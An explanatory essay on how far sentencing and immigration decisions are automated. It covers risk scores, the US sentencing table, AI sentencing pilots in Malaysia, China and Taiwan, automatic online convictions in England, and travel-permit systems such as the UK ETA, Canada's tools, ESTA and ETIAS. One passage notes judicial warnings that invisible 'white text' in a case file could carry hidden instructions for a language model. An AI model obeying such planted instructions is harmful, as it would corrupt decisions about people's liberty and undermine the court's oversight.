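# Fully automated sentencing and immigration decisions: how likely they are, and who would answer for them

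## What does it mean for a machine to take the final decision?

Automated decision-making in government means using software to do some or all of the work of deciding a person's case, such as whether to grant a visa or whether to send someone to prison and for how long. Courts and immigration authorities already use software to sort cases, estimate risks and check documents, but they usually say that a judge or an officer takes the final decision. The final decision is the act that changes a person's legal position, such as a sentence, a visa refusal or a removal order. A risk score or a draft judgment doesn't change that position until someone acts on it or an authority sets up its systems to act on it automatically.

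Two invented cases show where software could come in.

Terry is 28 and has pleaded guilty to breaking a man's jaw outside a pub in Leeds. He has four earlier convictions, and a Crown Court judge will sentence him in three weeks. A scheduling program could pick the judge. A language model could summarise the police file and the medical evidence in two pages. A probation officer could type Terry's age and record into a form that returns a percentage chance of reconviction. Another program could find the sentences that courts imposed for similar assaults and propose a range, and a language model could turn the proposal into sentencing remarks for the judge to read out. Or a program could issue the sentence without a judge.

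Nasrin, a bookkeeper in Dhaka, wants a short-stay visa to visit her brother in Lyon. Software could compare her fingerprints with those of earlier applicants, check her bank statements for signs of forgery, and place her application in a risk band that determines how closely an officer examines it. It could then recommend a refusal, draft the letter and send it.

### From display to decision

Nearly everything in these two stories is decision support, meaning that software informs, scores, summarises or recommends, and a human takes the final decision. The mildest form only displays information. Triage software sorts cases into queues that get more or less human scrutiny. Scoring software gives the person a number, while software that recommends also proposes an outcome. Drafting software writes up the outcome with its reasons, and probably influences the decision more than its name suggests,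 since an officer who disagrees with a finished letter has to write a new one. The most automated form is the solely automated decision, a final decision in which no human had any meaningful involvement in the individual case.

Even a use of AI that looks purely administrative can influence how a case is decided. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, the former British justice secretary and part-time judge Robert Buckland gives the example of assigning cases to judges. Judges differ in expertise and bias, so the choice of judge may affect the outcome.

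A ladder of this sort shows how much the software does, but not what its output is for. The legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto started from that question in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (*German Law Journal*, 2024). From a survey of the systems that European states use in migration and asylum, she found that software there takes over particular parts of the official's work but rarely replaces the official. She named three of these parts.

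Automated triage, in her narrow sense, only directs the workflow. After Brexit the UK received more than seven million applications from resident Europeans, and software assigned them to caseworkers by skill and experience. Automated suspicion flags a person for investigation. A British tool for detecting sham marriages sorted couples into green and red, and a red result could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. German asylum officials run a recording of an applicant's speech through dialect software, and a page of percentages for dialects such as Levantine and Gulf Arabic goes into the file.

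The harm from an error depends on the category. If triage sends a simple case to a senior caseworker, the caseworker can pass it on. A wrong red flag may lead to an official entering a couple's bedroom, and a wrong dialect reading can ruin an applicant's credibility on every other point. None of these is a solely automated decision. The categories also overlap in practice, because the same marriage score can be used as evidence when one of the couple later applies for permanent residence.

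Palmiotto distinguishes decision support from a solely automated decision by asking whether the outcome is a decision about an individual, and then what the human contributes to it. She follows official European data-protection guidelines, under which the human must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Human sign-off, the requirement that a person approve an outcome before it takes effect, is therefore not enough to show that a person made the decision. If an officer approves every refusal in Nasrin's queue without opening a file, the decisions are still solely automated, even though the officer's name is on each letter.

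An override is a human decision that departs from the software's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. A low rate of overrides may mean that the software is very good or that the officers have stopped checking.

### Rules, scores and language models

Three quite different kinds of software could produce the output, and arguments about "AI judges" often slide from one to another.

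The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules that officials wrote in advance. ETIAS, the European Union's scheme for travellers who need no visa, works this way at its core. It compares an application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, and if nothing matches, it issues the permit. Anyone with the rules and the facts can work out the result by hand. Such a system moves discretion from the officer at the desk to the people who drafted the rules and turned them into code, who never meet the applicant. If they provided no field for a fact, it cannot affect the result unless a rule sends unusual cases to a human.

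Statistical scores come from records of past cases. A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts about a person into an estimated chance of reoffending or missing court. The analysts who build one look at thousands of people whose later history they know, and find the weights that best connect the facts to the outcome. An invented formula for the chance of reconviction might run:

z = −1.5 + 0.3 × (earlier convictions) − 0.04 × (years of age above 18)

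chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Terry has four convictions and is ten years over 18, so z is −1.5 + 1.2 − 0.4, or −0.7, and the chance comes to about 33%. That means roughly a third of the people in the data with his age and record were reconvicted. Nobody can tell from the formula whether Terry belongs to that third. More elaborate systems built with machine learning use many more facts and combine them in ways too complex to write on one line, but their output is the same kind of estimate.

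The analysts' choice of what to predict matters a great deal. The formula above predicts a later event, but an asylum system trained on old asylum files would predict what earlier officials would have decided. Buckland imagines a country whose judges were biased against applicants from Chad. The software there would reproduce that bias and then learn from its own refusals.

Turning a score into a decision also requires fixed rules. Somebody has to decide that 33% counts as "medium", and that "medium" means supervision rather than custody.

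The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) explains that such models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next best word or part of a word. Given Terry's file and an instruction to sentence him, a model would write its remarks one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the file, the instruction and the words already produced. Developers also train the model further, rewarding correct and useful answers, so the results can be far better than this description suggests. However, no official wrote the rule that the model follows, and there is no short formula to inspect.

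Two consequences are specific to the courtroom. First, the machine produces its reasons by the same process as the number of months, so a fluent paragraph about Terry's difficult childhood doesn't prove that his childhood affected the sentence. Second, someone could use the case file to manipulate the decision. The judiciary's guidance warns of "white text", words that a human reader cannot see on the page but that software picks up, and that can carry hidden instructions. A character reference could in principle contain a line meant only for the model. The same guidance accepts the use of AI tools for summaries, if someone checks them, and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis, though that advice concerns the chatbots of October 2025.

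### What a sentencer has to weigh

For most serious offences, a court cannot simply look up the sentence, because one offence covers very different conduct. The Sentencing Council's *About sentencing guidelines* gives the example of assault, which ranges from a push in an argument that injures nobody to a planned gang attack that changes the victim's life.

The Sentencing Council's *General guideline* (2019) sets out the order in which courts in England and Wales should reason about a sentence. The court first assesses the seriousness of the offence, based on the harm done and the offender's culpability, meaning how much blame he bears. Terry's victim has a broken jaw. Terry's culpability depends on whether he went looking for the victim or lashed out after an insult, and the answer may depend on which witness the judge believes. At this stage the court ignores Terry's guilty plea and earlier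 convictions.

The court must also consider the five purposes of sentencing listed in the *Sentencing Act 2020*: punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to the people harmed. These purposes can conflict. If Terry has a job that he would lose by going to prison, rehabilitation may favour a community sentence while punishment favours custody, and Parliament did not specify how to weigh one against the other.

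The court then considers the aggravating factors, including the earlier convictions, and the mitigating factors. Under the guideline, the court decides how much weight each factor gets, and some may get none. Next it considers reductions for helping the prosecution and for the guilty plea. For certain listed offences, it also considers whether the offender is dangerous enough for an extended or life sentence. If there are several offences, it checks that the total sentence is proportionate. It then considers compensation and gives its reasons.

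The three kinds of software fit this sequence unevenly. A fixed rule can handle the reduction for a guilty plea, which is close to arithmetic. A risk score is relevant to dangerousness and protecting the public, but it doesn't measure blame and can even conflict with it. If Terry were 20 instead of 28, the invented formula would raise his chance of reconviction from 33% to about 41%, although courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. His four convictions could also count twice, once as an aggravating factor and once inside the score. Only a language model produces something that looks like the whole exercise, including the weight given to each factor.

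Parliament can reduce the room for judgement at any time. The *Sentencing Act 2026*, which became law in January, creates a presumption that prison terms of twelve months or less will be suspended. A computer could easily apply that presumption, but it is harder to write a rule for deciding when a case is unusual enough to depart from it.

The last duty on the list, giving reasons, is part of accountability, which requires a decision-maker to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Terry's judge explains the sentence in open court, and an appeal court can change it. The judiciary's guidance keeps judges accountable when they use AI by holding them personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name and requiring them to read the underlying documents. Who would be accountable if there were no judge is a separate problem.

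### Five immigration decisions that are not alike

Immigration decisions have little in common except the department that makes them. A travel permit such as ETIAS requires a check before departure on someone who does not need a visa. The decision depends largely on whether the traveller's details match a record, and a traveller who is wrongly refused usually misses a trip.

A visa decision needs more judgement. European law requires an individual assessment of security and of the risk that the applicant will migrate illegally, so the officer has to predict what Nasrin will do after her two weeks in Lyon. Her salary, her family in Dhaka and her travel history are evidence, but none of it is conclusive. If the officer wrongly refuses her, she won't get to see her brother, perhaps for years, though she can normally apply again.

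In one sense, an official has less discretion in an asylum case than in a visa case, because a person who meets the legal definition of a refugee is entitled to protection. But the facts are hard to establish. The applicant may have fled without papers, the events happened far away, and much depends on whether the account is credible. European rules require officials to assess the evidence individually and in cooperation with the applicant. A mistaken refusal can send someone back to prison, torture or death.

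Detention takes away a person's liberty without a conviction, often so that the state can carry out a removal. The official has to judge whether the person would otherwise abscond and whether a milder measure, such as regular reporting, would be enough. Removal is the physical act of expulsion. Much of it follows from earlier decisions, but family ties, illness or a change in the home country can still make it unlawful, and a successful appeal helps much less once the person has been removed.

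### Three questions in place of one

Whether machines will take "the final decision" depends on which part of this range is meant, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one part for evidence about another.

Palmiotto found solely automated decisions only for favourable permits (travel authorisations, and visas, residence or citizenship for people who plainly qualify). In ETIAS, and in Norway's processing of family immigration and citizenship, software can grant an application, and any case it does not grant goes to a human. Applicants have no reason to complain about a grant, so mistaken grants tend to come to light late, if at all. The human who receives the remaining cases also knows from the start that the software did not clear them.

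A court cannot automate only favourable decisions and leave the rest to a judge, because a sentence is never favourable in the sense that a visa is. The closest equivalent is a standard fine for a minor offence, where the person admits the facts, the law leaves little to weigh, and the state can refund the money if the decision was wrong. Buckland asks whether thousands of such "formulaic matters", including straightforward traffic offences, need a fully qualified judge, or whether a trained clerk or an algorithm could deal with them.

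The remaining question is about prison, asylum refusal, removal and immigration detention. These decisions go against the person and require wide judgement, and nobody can give back the lost years or undo what happens to someone after removal. Terry's case belongs in this group. Nasrin's doesn't fit neatly in any group, because a visa refusal requires nearly as much judgement as these decisions but does harm closer to that of a fine.

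## How far has sentencing been automated?

Federal courts in the United States have come closer than any other large court system to fixing prison terms by formula, and they did it without a computer. From November 1987 until January 2005, judges had to take most sentences from a range in a printed table and could leave that range only for unusual reasons. Judges still use the table, but it no longer binds them.

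### Sentencing by table

Congress set up the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write the federal sentencing guidelines, the rules behind the table. The Congressional Research Service (2015) compares the procedure to filling out an income tax return. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43, which gives the row, and a criminal history category from I to VI, which gives the column. Each of the 258 boxes contains a sentencing range in months.

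Suppose Terry had broken the man's jaw on an American military base instead of in Leeds, and that the assault and the injury together come to offence level 18. A prompt guilty plea normally takes off three levels, which leaves 15. Earlier convictions add up to three points each, depending mainly on the sentence, and four minor ones at one point each would put him in criminal history category III. The sentencing range would then be 24 to 30 months, which is also the U.S. Sentencing Commission's worked example in Justia's *Sentencing Table* (2005), a copy of that year's manual. At level 20 with a clean record, the range is 33 to 41 months. A long record can matter more than the offence. In the commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), level 12 carries 10 to 16 months in the lowest criminal history category and 30 to 37 months in the highest.

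A spreadsheet could do all of this. The hard part was deciding what to enter, such as how bad the injury was, how much of a drug shipment belonged to the defendant, or whether he had led the others. The table stopped being binding because the judge, rather than a jury, decided those facts.

A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine. On that verdict and his record, the table allowed at most 262 months, just under 22 years. At the sentencing hearing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had also possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings moved him to a range that started at 360 months, and the judge imposed that minimum of 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated his right to a jury trial. Any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction,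 must be admitted by the defendant or proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. As a remedy, a different majority of the justices struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding.

The objection concerned who had established the facts that went into the table, not whether the table was too mechanical. I think this matters for any proposal to let software set binding sentences from a case file, since the software would need the same facts and somebody would still have to prove them.

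The table remains influential as advice. Under the procedure in force since November 2025, the judge finds the range, then weighs the other factors in the statute to reach a sentence that is "sufficient but not greater than necessary" (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* still calls the guidelines the starting point and anchor for every federal sentence. In fiscal year 2025, courts placed 65,678 people on the table, 52% of them in the lowest criminal history category, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals in Each Offense Level and Criminal History Category*.

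### Risk scores before trial and at sentence

The guidelines are based on what someone did, whereas the risk assessment instruments that many American courts use estimate what someone will do next. Judges receive results from the two best-known instruments, the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, at different stages.

The Arnold foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment in the early 2010s to help judges decide, at the first hearing after an arrest, whether to release a defendant until trial. A court officer fills it in from police and court records without interviewing anyone. It uses nine facts, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and the foundation publishes the points for each. The defendant receives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence.

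Terry, in the earlier example, has four minor convictions, no pending charge, no missed hearings and no time in jail. He is over 22, so he gets no points for his age. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets one point for having a minor conviction, whether he has one or four, and that converts to a score of 2. On the violence scale, he gets two points for the present charge and one for having any conviction, for a total of three. The flag appears at four points, so a single old conviction for violence would trigger it. A clerk could do the calculation on paper. Local officials also draw up a grid that turns each pair of scores into suggested release conditions. The judge sees the scores and the suggestion and may reject both.

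COMPAS, a commercial product of the company now called Equivant, is less transparent. Its questionnaire has more than 130 items, some of which an official completes from the file and some of which come from an interview. The questions extend to friends' arrests and how often the person has moved house. The company has described its scale for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

violence score = a × (history of violence) + b × (history of breaking conditions) + c × (problems with education and work) − d × (age) − e × (age at first arrest)

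It has not disclosed the weights a to e. The software then ranks the total against a comparison group and reports a number from 1 to 10. A score of 8 means the total is higher than roughly 70% of the group's totals, but it is easy to misread as an 80% chance of a violent crime.

In Wisconsin, corrections officials may attach risk scores to the report that a judge reads before sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed this, with conditions, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defence can also see the scores, but not how the company that produces them weighted the answers used to calculate them.

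Most risk assessment tools add up a few inputs to produce a score, even when they are marketed as artificial intelligence. Neither tool proposes a sentence length, and the Public Safety Assessment isn't meant for sentencing.

### Software that proposes a sentence or writes the judgment

In February 2020, courts in the Malaysian state of Sabah began using an AI sentencing tool. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the tool was used for two offences, drug possession and rape, in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* says the judiciary developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a technology company, and connected it to the electronic court files. The tool compared each new case with those in the courts' database from 2014 to 2019 and recommended a sentence. The magistrate still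 passed the sentence, according to *Sabah court passed four sentences with AI assistance*, an account of the tool's first uses.

The purpose was consistency with past sentences, including any that had been too harsh. Of the two offences, possession is easier to grade by seriousness because that depends largely on the weight of the drug, whereas no single measurement determines the seriousness of a rape.

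In Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020), Malaysia's chief justice, Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat, said the courts could not rely completely on technology. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose client received an AI-assisted sentence, was uneasy that the courts were using the tool before lawyers, judges and the public understood it. By then the pilot had gone nationwide and was due to finish in April 2022, but The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) noted that it wasn't clear how the courts would use the tools afterwards. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) still presents Malaysia, which was then reviewing its whole criminal justice system, as a pioneer. It is unclear whether magistrates still consult the tool in 2026.

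China has the largest programme. Under its "smart court" policy, national and local systems search for similar cases, draft judgments and offer the public some automated procedures, according to Ferrari's (2026) law review article on AI in the courts. Software in Jiangsu province has also warned judges when a proposed sentence differs greatly from those in similar cases. The judge still decides, but the warning makes it more awkward to impose such a sentence.

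China's official limit on these systems is stricter than their foreign reputation suggests. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that forbids software to decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and allows its output to serve only as a reference. Judges remain responsible for their judgments. The opinion doesn't show how often a judge with a heavy caseload rewrites a draft, a question usually overlooked both in claims that China already has "AI judges" and in official assurances to the contrary.

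Taiwan came close to introducing a tool for drafting criminal judgments but stopped. In August 2023 its Judicial Yuan, the body that runs the courts, was preparing to test a language model on cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters. An unnamed source told the Taipei Times (2023) that the model was mT5, trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021. mT5 was a small model even in 2023. Workload explains the choice of cases. Criminal judges were handling almost 60 cases a month, and a quarter of them were for drink-driving.

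According to *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a summary by the law firm Winkler Partners, the judge was to establish the facts, apply the law and choose the sentence, and could then adopt, change or discard the draft. But the system worked from the indictment, the prosecutor's statement of the accusation. A draft made this way begins with one side's account of the facts, and the judge has to notice anything that account left out.

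The Taiwan Bar Association and the Judicial Reform Foundation were among the groups that objected, a later Taipei Times article (2023) reported. In October the Judicial Yuan announced that it was writing guidelines and would reconsider the launch date. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026), a Taiwanese master's thesis, describes the system as suspended. Liu would keep generative AI out of fact-finding and legal reasoning, but would generally allow it for routine enforcement papers if a person confirms them at the end.

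Courts in Taiwan seem to be exploring AI for work other than sentencing. A June press release from Taichung District Court, *響應司法數位轉型* (2026) ("Responding to the judiciary's digital transformation"), reports that the court sent its civil enforcement staff to learn from another court's use of AI. For sentencing, the Judicial Yuan has offered an AI-based information system about past sentences since February 2023. Su (2026) argues in *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* ("Judicial resilience in the age of AI") that this system may conflict with due process, equality and the principle that punishment should fit the crime. If Su is right, a tool that only informs the judge can raise constitutional doubts as serious as those about a tool that writes the judgment.

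Los Angeles is trying something similar to Taiwan's plan, but in civil rather than criminal cases. In February 2026 about six judges there began using a program called Learned Hand to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). A judge can still change a tentative ruling after hearing the parties.

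### Convicted online, with no magistrate

England and Wales have legislated for criminal convictions and penalties without any judge, which none of these systems provides for. The offences are travelling on a train or tram without a valid ticket and fishing without a rod licence.

Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* allows "automatic online conviction" for certain minor offences that cannot lead to prison. Suppose an inspector catches Joe on a train without a ticket. The prosecutor sends him a written notice that offers the online option alongside the ordinary ones. Under the original proposal, as The Legal Education Foundation describes it, Joe logs on, reads the evidence against him and sees the penalty in advance. If he pleads guilty, offers no mitigating circumstances and agrees to be convicted this way, the system convicts him and issues the penalty.

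The amount does not depend on anything about Joe. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, it consists of a set fine, a surcharge that is a percentage of the fine, standard prosecution costs and, where appropriate, compensation such as the unpaid fare. Joe can withdraw during a short cooling-off period. After that, schedule 2 to the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* rules out the usual appeal to the Crown Court, although a magistrates' court can set aside a conviction or penalty it considers unjust.

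This decision would be both solely automated and adverse. The Ministry of Justice nevertheless insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". That is fair in the sense that no program would choose the punishment, because the regulations fix the fine and Joe accepts it. But it is a less fair description of the process, since a computer would turn a form into a criminal conviction without any official having looked at the case.

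It is doubtful that anyone has yet been convicted in this way. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought section 3, which allows such convictions, into force in November 2023. But the procedure cannot be used without further regulations that name the offences and set the fines. A June 2024 copy of those regulations, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), is marked as a draft that ministers had not yet made. It is unclear whether they have made the regulations since.

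The ministry chose the three offences because they are straightforward and common, and already attract fairly predictable penalties. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024), most respondents to a 2016 consultation accepted the principle, while 20% disagreed, some because no judge would be involved. Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, similarly complained about cases that pass through the system without any court involvement.

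Joe's case illustrates their worry. Perhaps the ticket machine at his station was broken, which might give him a defence. He doesn't know it could be a defence, and a lawyer would cost more than the fine, so he clicks "guilty" to be done with it. A magistrate who read an explanation from him might ask a question. The online form has no place for an explanation, because anyone who wants to offer one must use another procedure.

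Without the online form, Joe's case would usually go through the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate decides from the written papers, without a hearing. In 2024 the chief magistrate ruled that train companies had used this procedure for fare offences to which it did not apply, which led to the cancellation of tens of thousands of convictions. A magistrate had handled every one of those cases. Removing the magistrate could still do harm, but this suggests that critics who compare the online form with a careful hearing are comparing it with something few people in Joe's position get.

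Evidence about online pleas would help to settle the matter, but there was very little in 2021. Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021) records an opposition speaker's complaint that the government had published no figures on how people used an online system introduced in 2015 for motoring offences, including how many pleaded guilty. The ministry has promised to publish how many people receive the offer under the new procedure, how many accept it and how many change their minds. It also plans to review the procedure within two years of its start, with a view to adding more offences. The statute would still limit the procedure to offences that do not carry a prison sentence.

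Speeding fines look even more automatic, but a driver can settle one without a conviction. In England, a camera records the speed and number plate, and the registered keeper receives a notice asking who was driving. The machine produces the evidence and much of the paperwork. In an ordinary case, the driver is then offered a fixed penalty of £100 and three points on the licence, and accepting it ends the matter. A driver who refuses goes before a court. The online procedure also begins with an offer, but Joe comes out of it with a criminal conviction.

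### The Estonian robot judge

The "robot judge" that Estonia was reported to be planning in 2019 would have handled small claims over debts and broken contracts, not criminal sentencing. Estonia is nevertheless often described as having already replaced judges, a story that goes back to a March 2019 article in *Wired* that other outlets repeated. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), for example, reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design the system.

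The Estonian Ministry of Justice denies that the AI judge project existed. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry calls the *Wired* article misleading and says there had not been "even an ambition" for such a project in the Estonian public sector. It was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions.

The ministry did plan to automate one procedure, the order for payment, in which a creditor asks the court to order a debtor to pay. One department of one courthouse handles these orders, which make up about half of Estonia's civil cases. Court officials run the process, and the software already generates and sends the documents, without a signature. As in Joe's case, the software can finish the process only if the other side doesn't object. If the debtor objects, the claim leaves this procedure and a court has to examine it.

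## Which immigration decisions do computers already take alone?

Immigration authorities have handed more decisions to software than the courts have. In several countries, software grants permission to travel without an official looking at the application. In Canada, it also decides one part of some applications for visas and permanent residence. Nearly all of these decisions favour the applicant. The usual rule is that software may grant an application but only a person may refuse it. Britain and Canada follow this rule, but the United States probably doesn't. Even where the rule applies, the person who refuses an application may be required to do so.

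This section covers software that completes an immigration decision, or a legally required part of one, by itself. It excludes decision support, such as tools that sort visa applications, lay out files for an officer or score people for detention.

### A British travel permit, from form to outcome

Hana, a fictional New Zealander, wants to spend a week with a friend in Bristol. She doesn't need a visa for a short visit, but since January 2025 New Zealanders have needed an Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA), and she can't board her flight without one. The ETA only allows her to travel, so she still needs permission to enter when she lands.

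An applicant for a UK Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) pays £20 in an app, enters her passport details, uploads a photograph of her face and answers a few questions about her past. The software tries to confirm her identity and checks the records of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for adverse information. If it confirms her identity and finds nothing adverse, it grants the permit. Most applicants who use the app get an automatic decision within minutes, according to the Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) factsheet* (2026).

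Under the Home Office's staff instructions, *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), only officials reject or refuse applications. An official considers Hana's application only if the software can't establish her identity or finds potentially adverse information about her, or if she has declared a criminal record or involvement in war crimes, terrorism or extremism. If the problem is her identity, the official checks it and accepts or rejects the application, and she can apply again after a rejection. If the problem is something in her past, the official investigates and then grants or refuses the permit.

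That person has little freedom, however. The Home Office tells its officials not to use discretion, and they must refuse anyone who fails the suitability requirements. A conviction in the last twelve months is enough for refusal, however minor the offence, and so is a prison sentence of a year or more, even one suspended decades ago. If a court fined Hana for shoplifting eleven months ago, the official has to refuse her. If she had applied two months later, that rule would not have applied. Some of the other grounds do call for judgement, such as whether her presence would be "conducive to the public good". But a program could apply the twelve-month rule as well as any official. The official can add a check that the conviction exists, is Hana's and meets the threshold.

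Hana cannot appeal against a refusal or ask for an administrative review, in which the Home Office checks its own decision for mistakes. She can't correct a mistake on the form after submitting it, and if she tries to withdraw the application, the official has to decide it anyway. She could ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but that would cost far more than the £20 permit, so in practice she has to apply for a visit visa.

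Data-protection law gives people the right to have a human review a solely automated decision, but in this scheme only the grants are solely automated. The right therefore belongs to people who already have their permit, and they have one month to use it. In *Supplementary written evidence* to a House of Lords committee in 2024, the immigration lawyer Sophie Barrett-Brown called the right redundant. The only use she could think of was when a technical fault gave someone a permit shorter than the normal two years. Under the Home Office's *Electronic travel authorisation* privacy notice, travellers who don't want software to decide can apply for a visit visa instead.

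The Home Office had issued 24.8 million ETAs by the end of 2025, a little over two years after the scheme opened. That total includes some that officials granted, and the factsheet describes the automated share only as "most". The first figures, which Barrett-Brown quotes, cover October to December 2023, when only Qataris could apply. About 99% of those applications succeeded (12,076 of 12,190), but the figures don't show how often an official had to step in.

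Barrett-Brown assumes that the software is a model that learned from past decisions and could repeat their prejudices in its referrals. The Home Office instead describes a set of database checks and declared answers, which would need no such model. But it has removed parts of the published instructions, including most of the detail on identity checks, so outsiders can't be certain that nothing else triggers a referral.

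### Half a decision in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, lets software make the whole decision for a few kinds of permit. For a longer list, it automates only one of the findings the law requires before approval.

If Nasrin's brother had settled in Montreal instead of Lyon, she would need a Canadian visitor visa to see him. To get one, she would have to be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility means meeting the programme's requirements, which for a visitor include showing that she will leave at the end of her stay. Admissibility means there is no reason to keep her out, such as a criminal record or a threat to security.

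The process has three steps. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes them for a similar application, the visitor record, which is for people already in Canada. First, a tool separates routine applications from complex ones. It then approves the eligibility of the routine ones and sends the complex ones to an officer for a full review. Finally, an officer checks the admissibility of the routine applicants and decides whether to grant the application. The officer can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility, but doesn't have to reassess it. So if Nasrin's file counts as routine, it's possible that nobody in the department has thought hard about whether she will go home.

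IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, an official inventory, lists the same division of labour for visitor visas, some work permits and applications for permanent residence by the spouses and partners of Canadians. For privately sponsored refugees, software can approve the sponsor, but an officer assesses the refugee's eligibility and admissibility. Software gives final approval in only two of the inventory's entries, and only to some applications. The two entries are the electronic travel authorization (eTA), Canada's equivalent of the British permit, and a temporary scheme for emergency travel from Ukraine.

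Officers wrote all the rules for those two schemes. For visitor visas and family applications, some of the rules came from machine learning. Software searched the department's old files for patterns in applications that officers were very likely to approve, and the department turned those patterns into fixed "if-then" rules. To give an invented example, a rule might approve an applicant's eligibility if they have visited Canada in the last five years, left on time, and have no adverse information on file. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review each rule before the department uses it, and the system can't write new rules on its own.

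The department can inspect a rule of this kind far more easily than a language model, but outsiders can't, because the department keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud. The machine-made rules come from earlier officers' approvals, so they can carry forward old bias, as in Buckland's example of applicants from Chad. Here, though, the tool would send the people affected to the slower queue rather than refuse them, and the officer there may or may not share the bias.

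IRCC says its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. Any case that doesn't qualify as routine goes to an officer with no negative finding attached. For visitor records, the department says officers approve most of these applications. If an officer refuses one, the applicant can usually ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision.

IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives the department's best figure for volume. Automation based on machine-made rules has "assessed" more than 7 million applications since managers approved the approach in 2017. "Assessed" presumably covers the applications that the tools passed to an officer as well as those whose eligibility they approved, so the number of automated findings must be smaller, but the strategy doesn't say by how much. An officer takes the final decisions, so the figure doesn't count those either.

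In the same document the department promises that its AI systems "never run autonomously" and that it is not looking to adopt fully autonomous AI. These commitments don't cover the travel permits that software approves with no officer involved, because IRCC classes the travel authorization as simple rule-based automation, not as AI. It is reluctant to use systems that learn and adapt by themselves, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce. A government can therefore keep a promise that AI will not decide cases while letting other software decide many of them.

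### American denials

The United States has run its Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) since 2008, for citizens of the roughly forty countries whose nationals can visit without a visa. Barrett-Brown, whose firm also practises American immigration law, describes it as fully automated, with no human taking part in approving or denying an application.

Her example of what can go wrong is that Hana accidentally selects "yes" when the form asks whether she has ever engaged in terrorism, espionage, sabotage or genocide. The system will then deny her application and any later ones. If she made the same mistake on the British form, an official would have to investigate before refusing her application.

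If denied, Hana would need a visa, which requires an interview at an American embassy or consulate. When Barrett-Brown wrote, after a hearing in March 2024, the first free appointment in London was in August or September. Hana also couldn't challenge the denial in court, because section 217 of the US Immigration and Nationality Act bars judges from reviewing eligibility decisions under the system.

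If this account is right, ESTA breaks the rule that only a person may refuse. But the account comes from a law firm, not the American government, and it describes what clients experience. Clients might not know if an officer checks a doubtful match, and the official advice to apply at least 72 hours before travelling is consistent with some checking of that kind. I would guess the account is correct at least where an answer on the form disqualifies the applicant outright, since an officer would have nothing to look up.

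An ESTA denial changes Hana's legal position. Before it, she could have travelled without a visa. Now she can't, and she may miss the trip. A defender of ESTA could reply that this isn't really a refusal, because she has only lost the fast route and a consular officer will decide whether she can visit. That is partly right, but the British refusal has the same effect, and the Home Office still insists that a human make it.

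It is harder to say whether US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles applications for work permits, residence and citizenship, approves any type of application without an officer. Faster processing or automated background checks wouldn't show that it does, since an officer could still make the final decision.

### Europe's permit and Australia's statute

ETIAS, the planned European travel permit, has the most detailed rules of any of these schemes. If the automatic checks produce a match, known as a hit, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) gives officials in a central unit twelve hours to check whether it concerns the applicant. A wanted woman might, for example, have the same name and date of birth as Hana. The officials then delete the false hit, and the computer issues the permit if there are no others. If the hit is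 genuine, or they still doubt her identity, the case goes to officials in one of the member states, who can grant or refuse the permit.

Those officials must refuse if the passport is listed as lost or stolen in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, or if a country has entered an alert there to keep the traveller out. For most other hits, such as an earlier overstay, they must assess the risk and decide for themselves.

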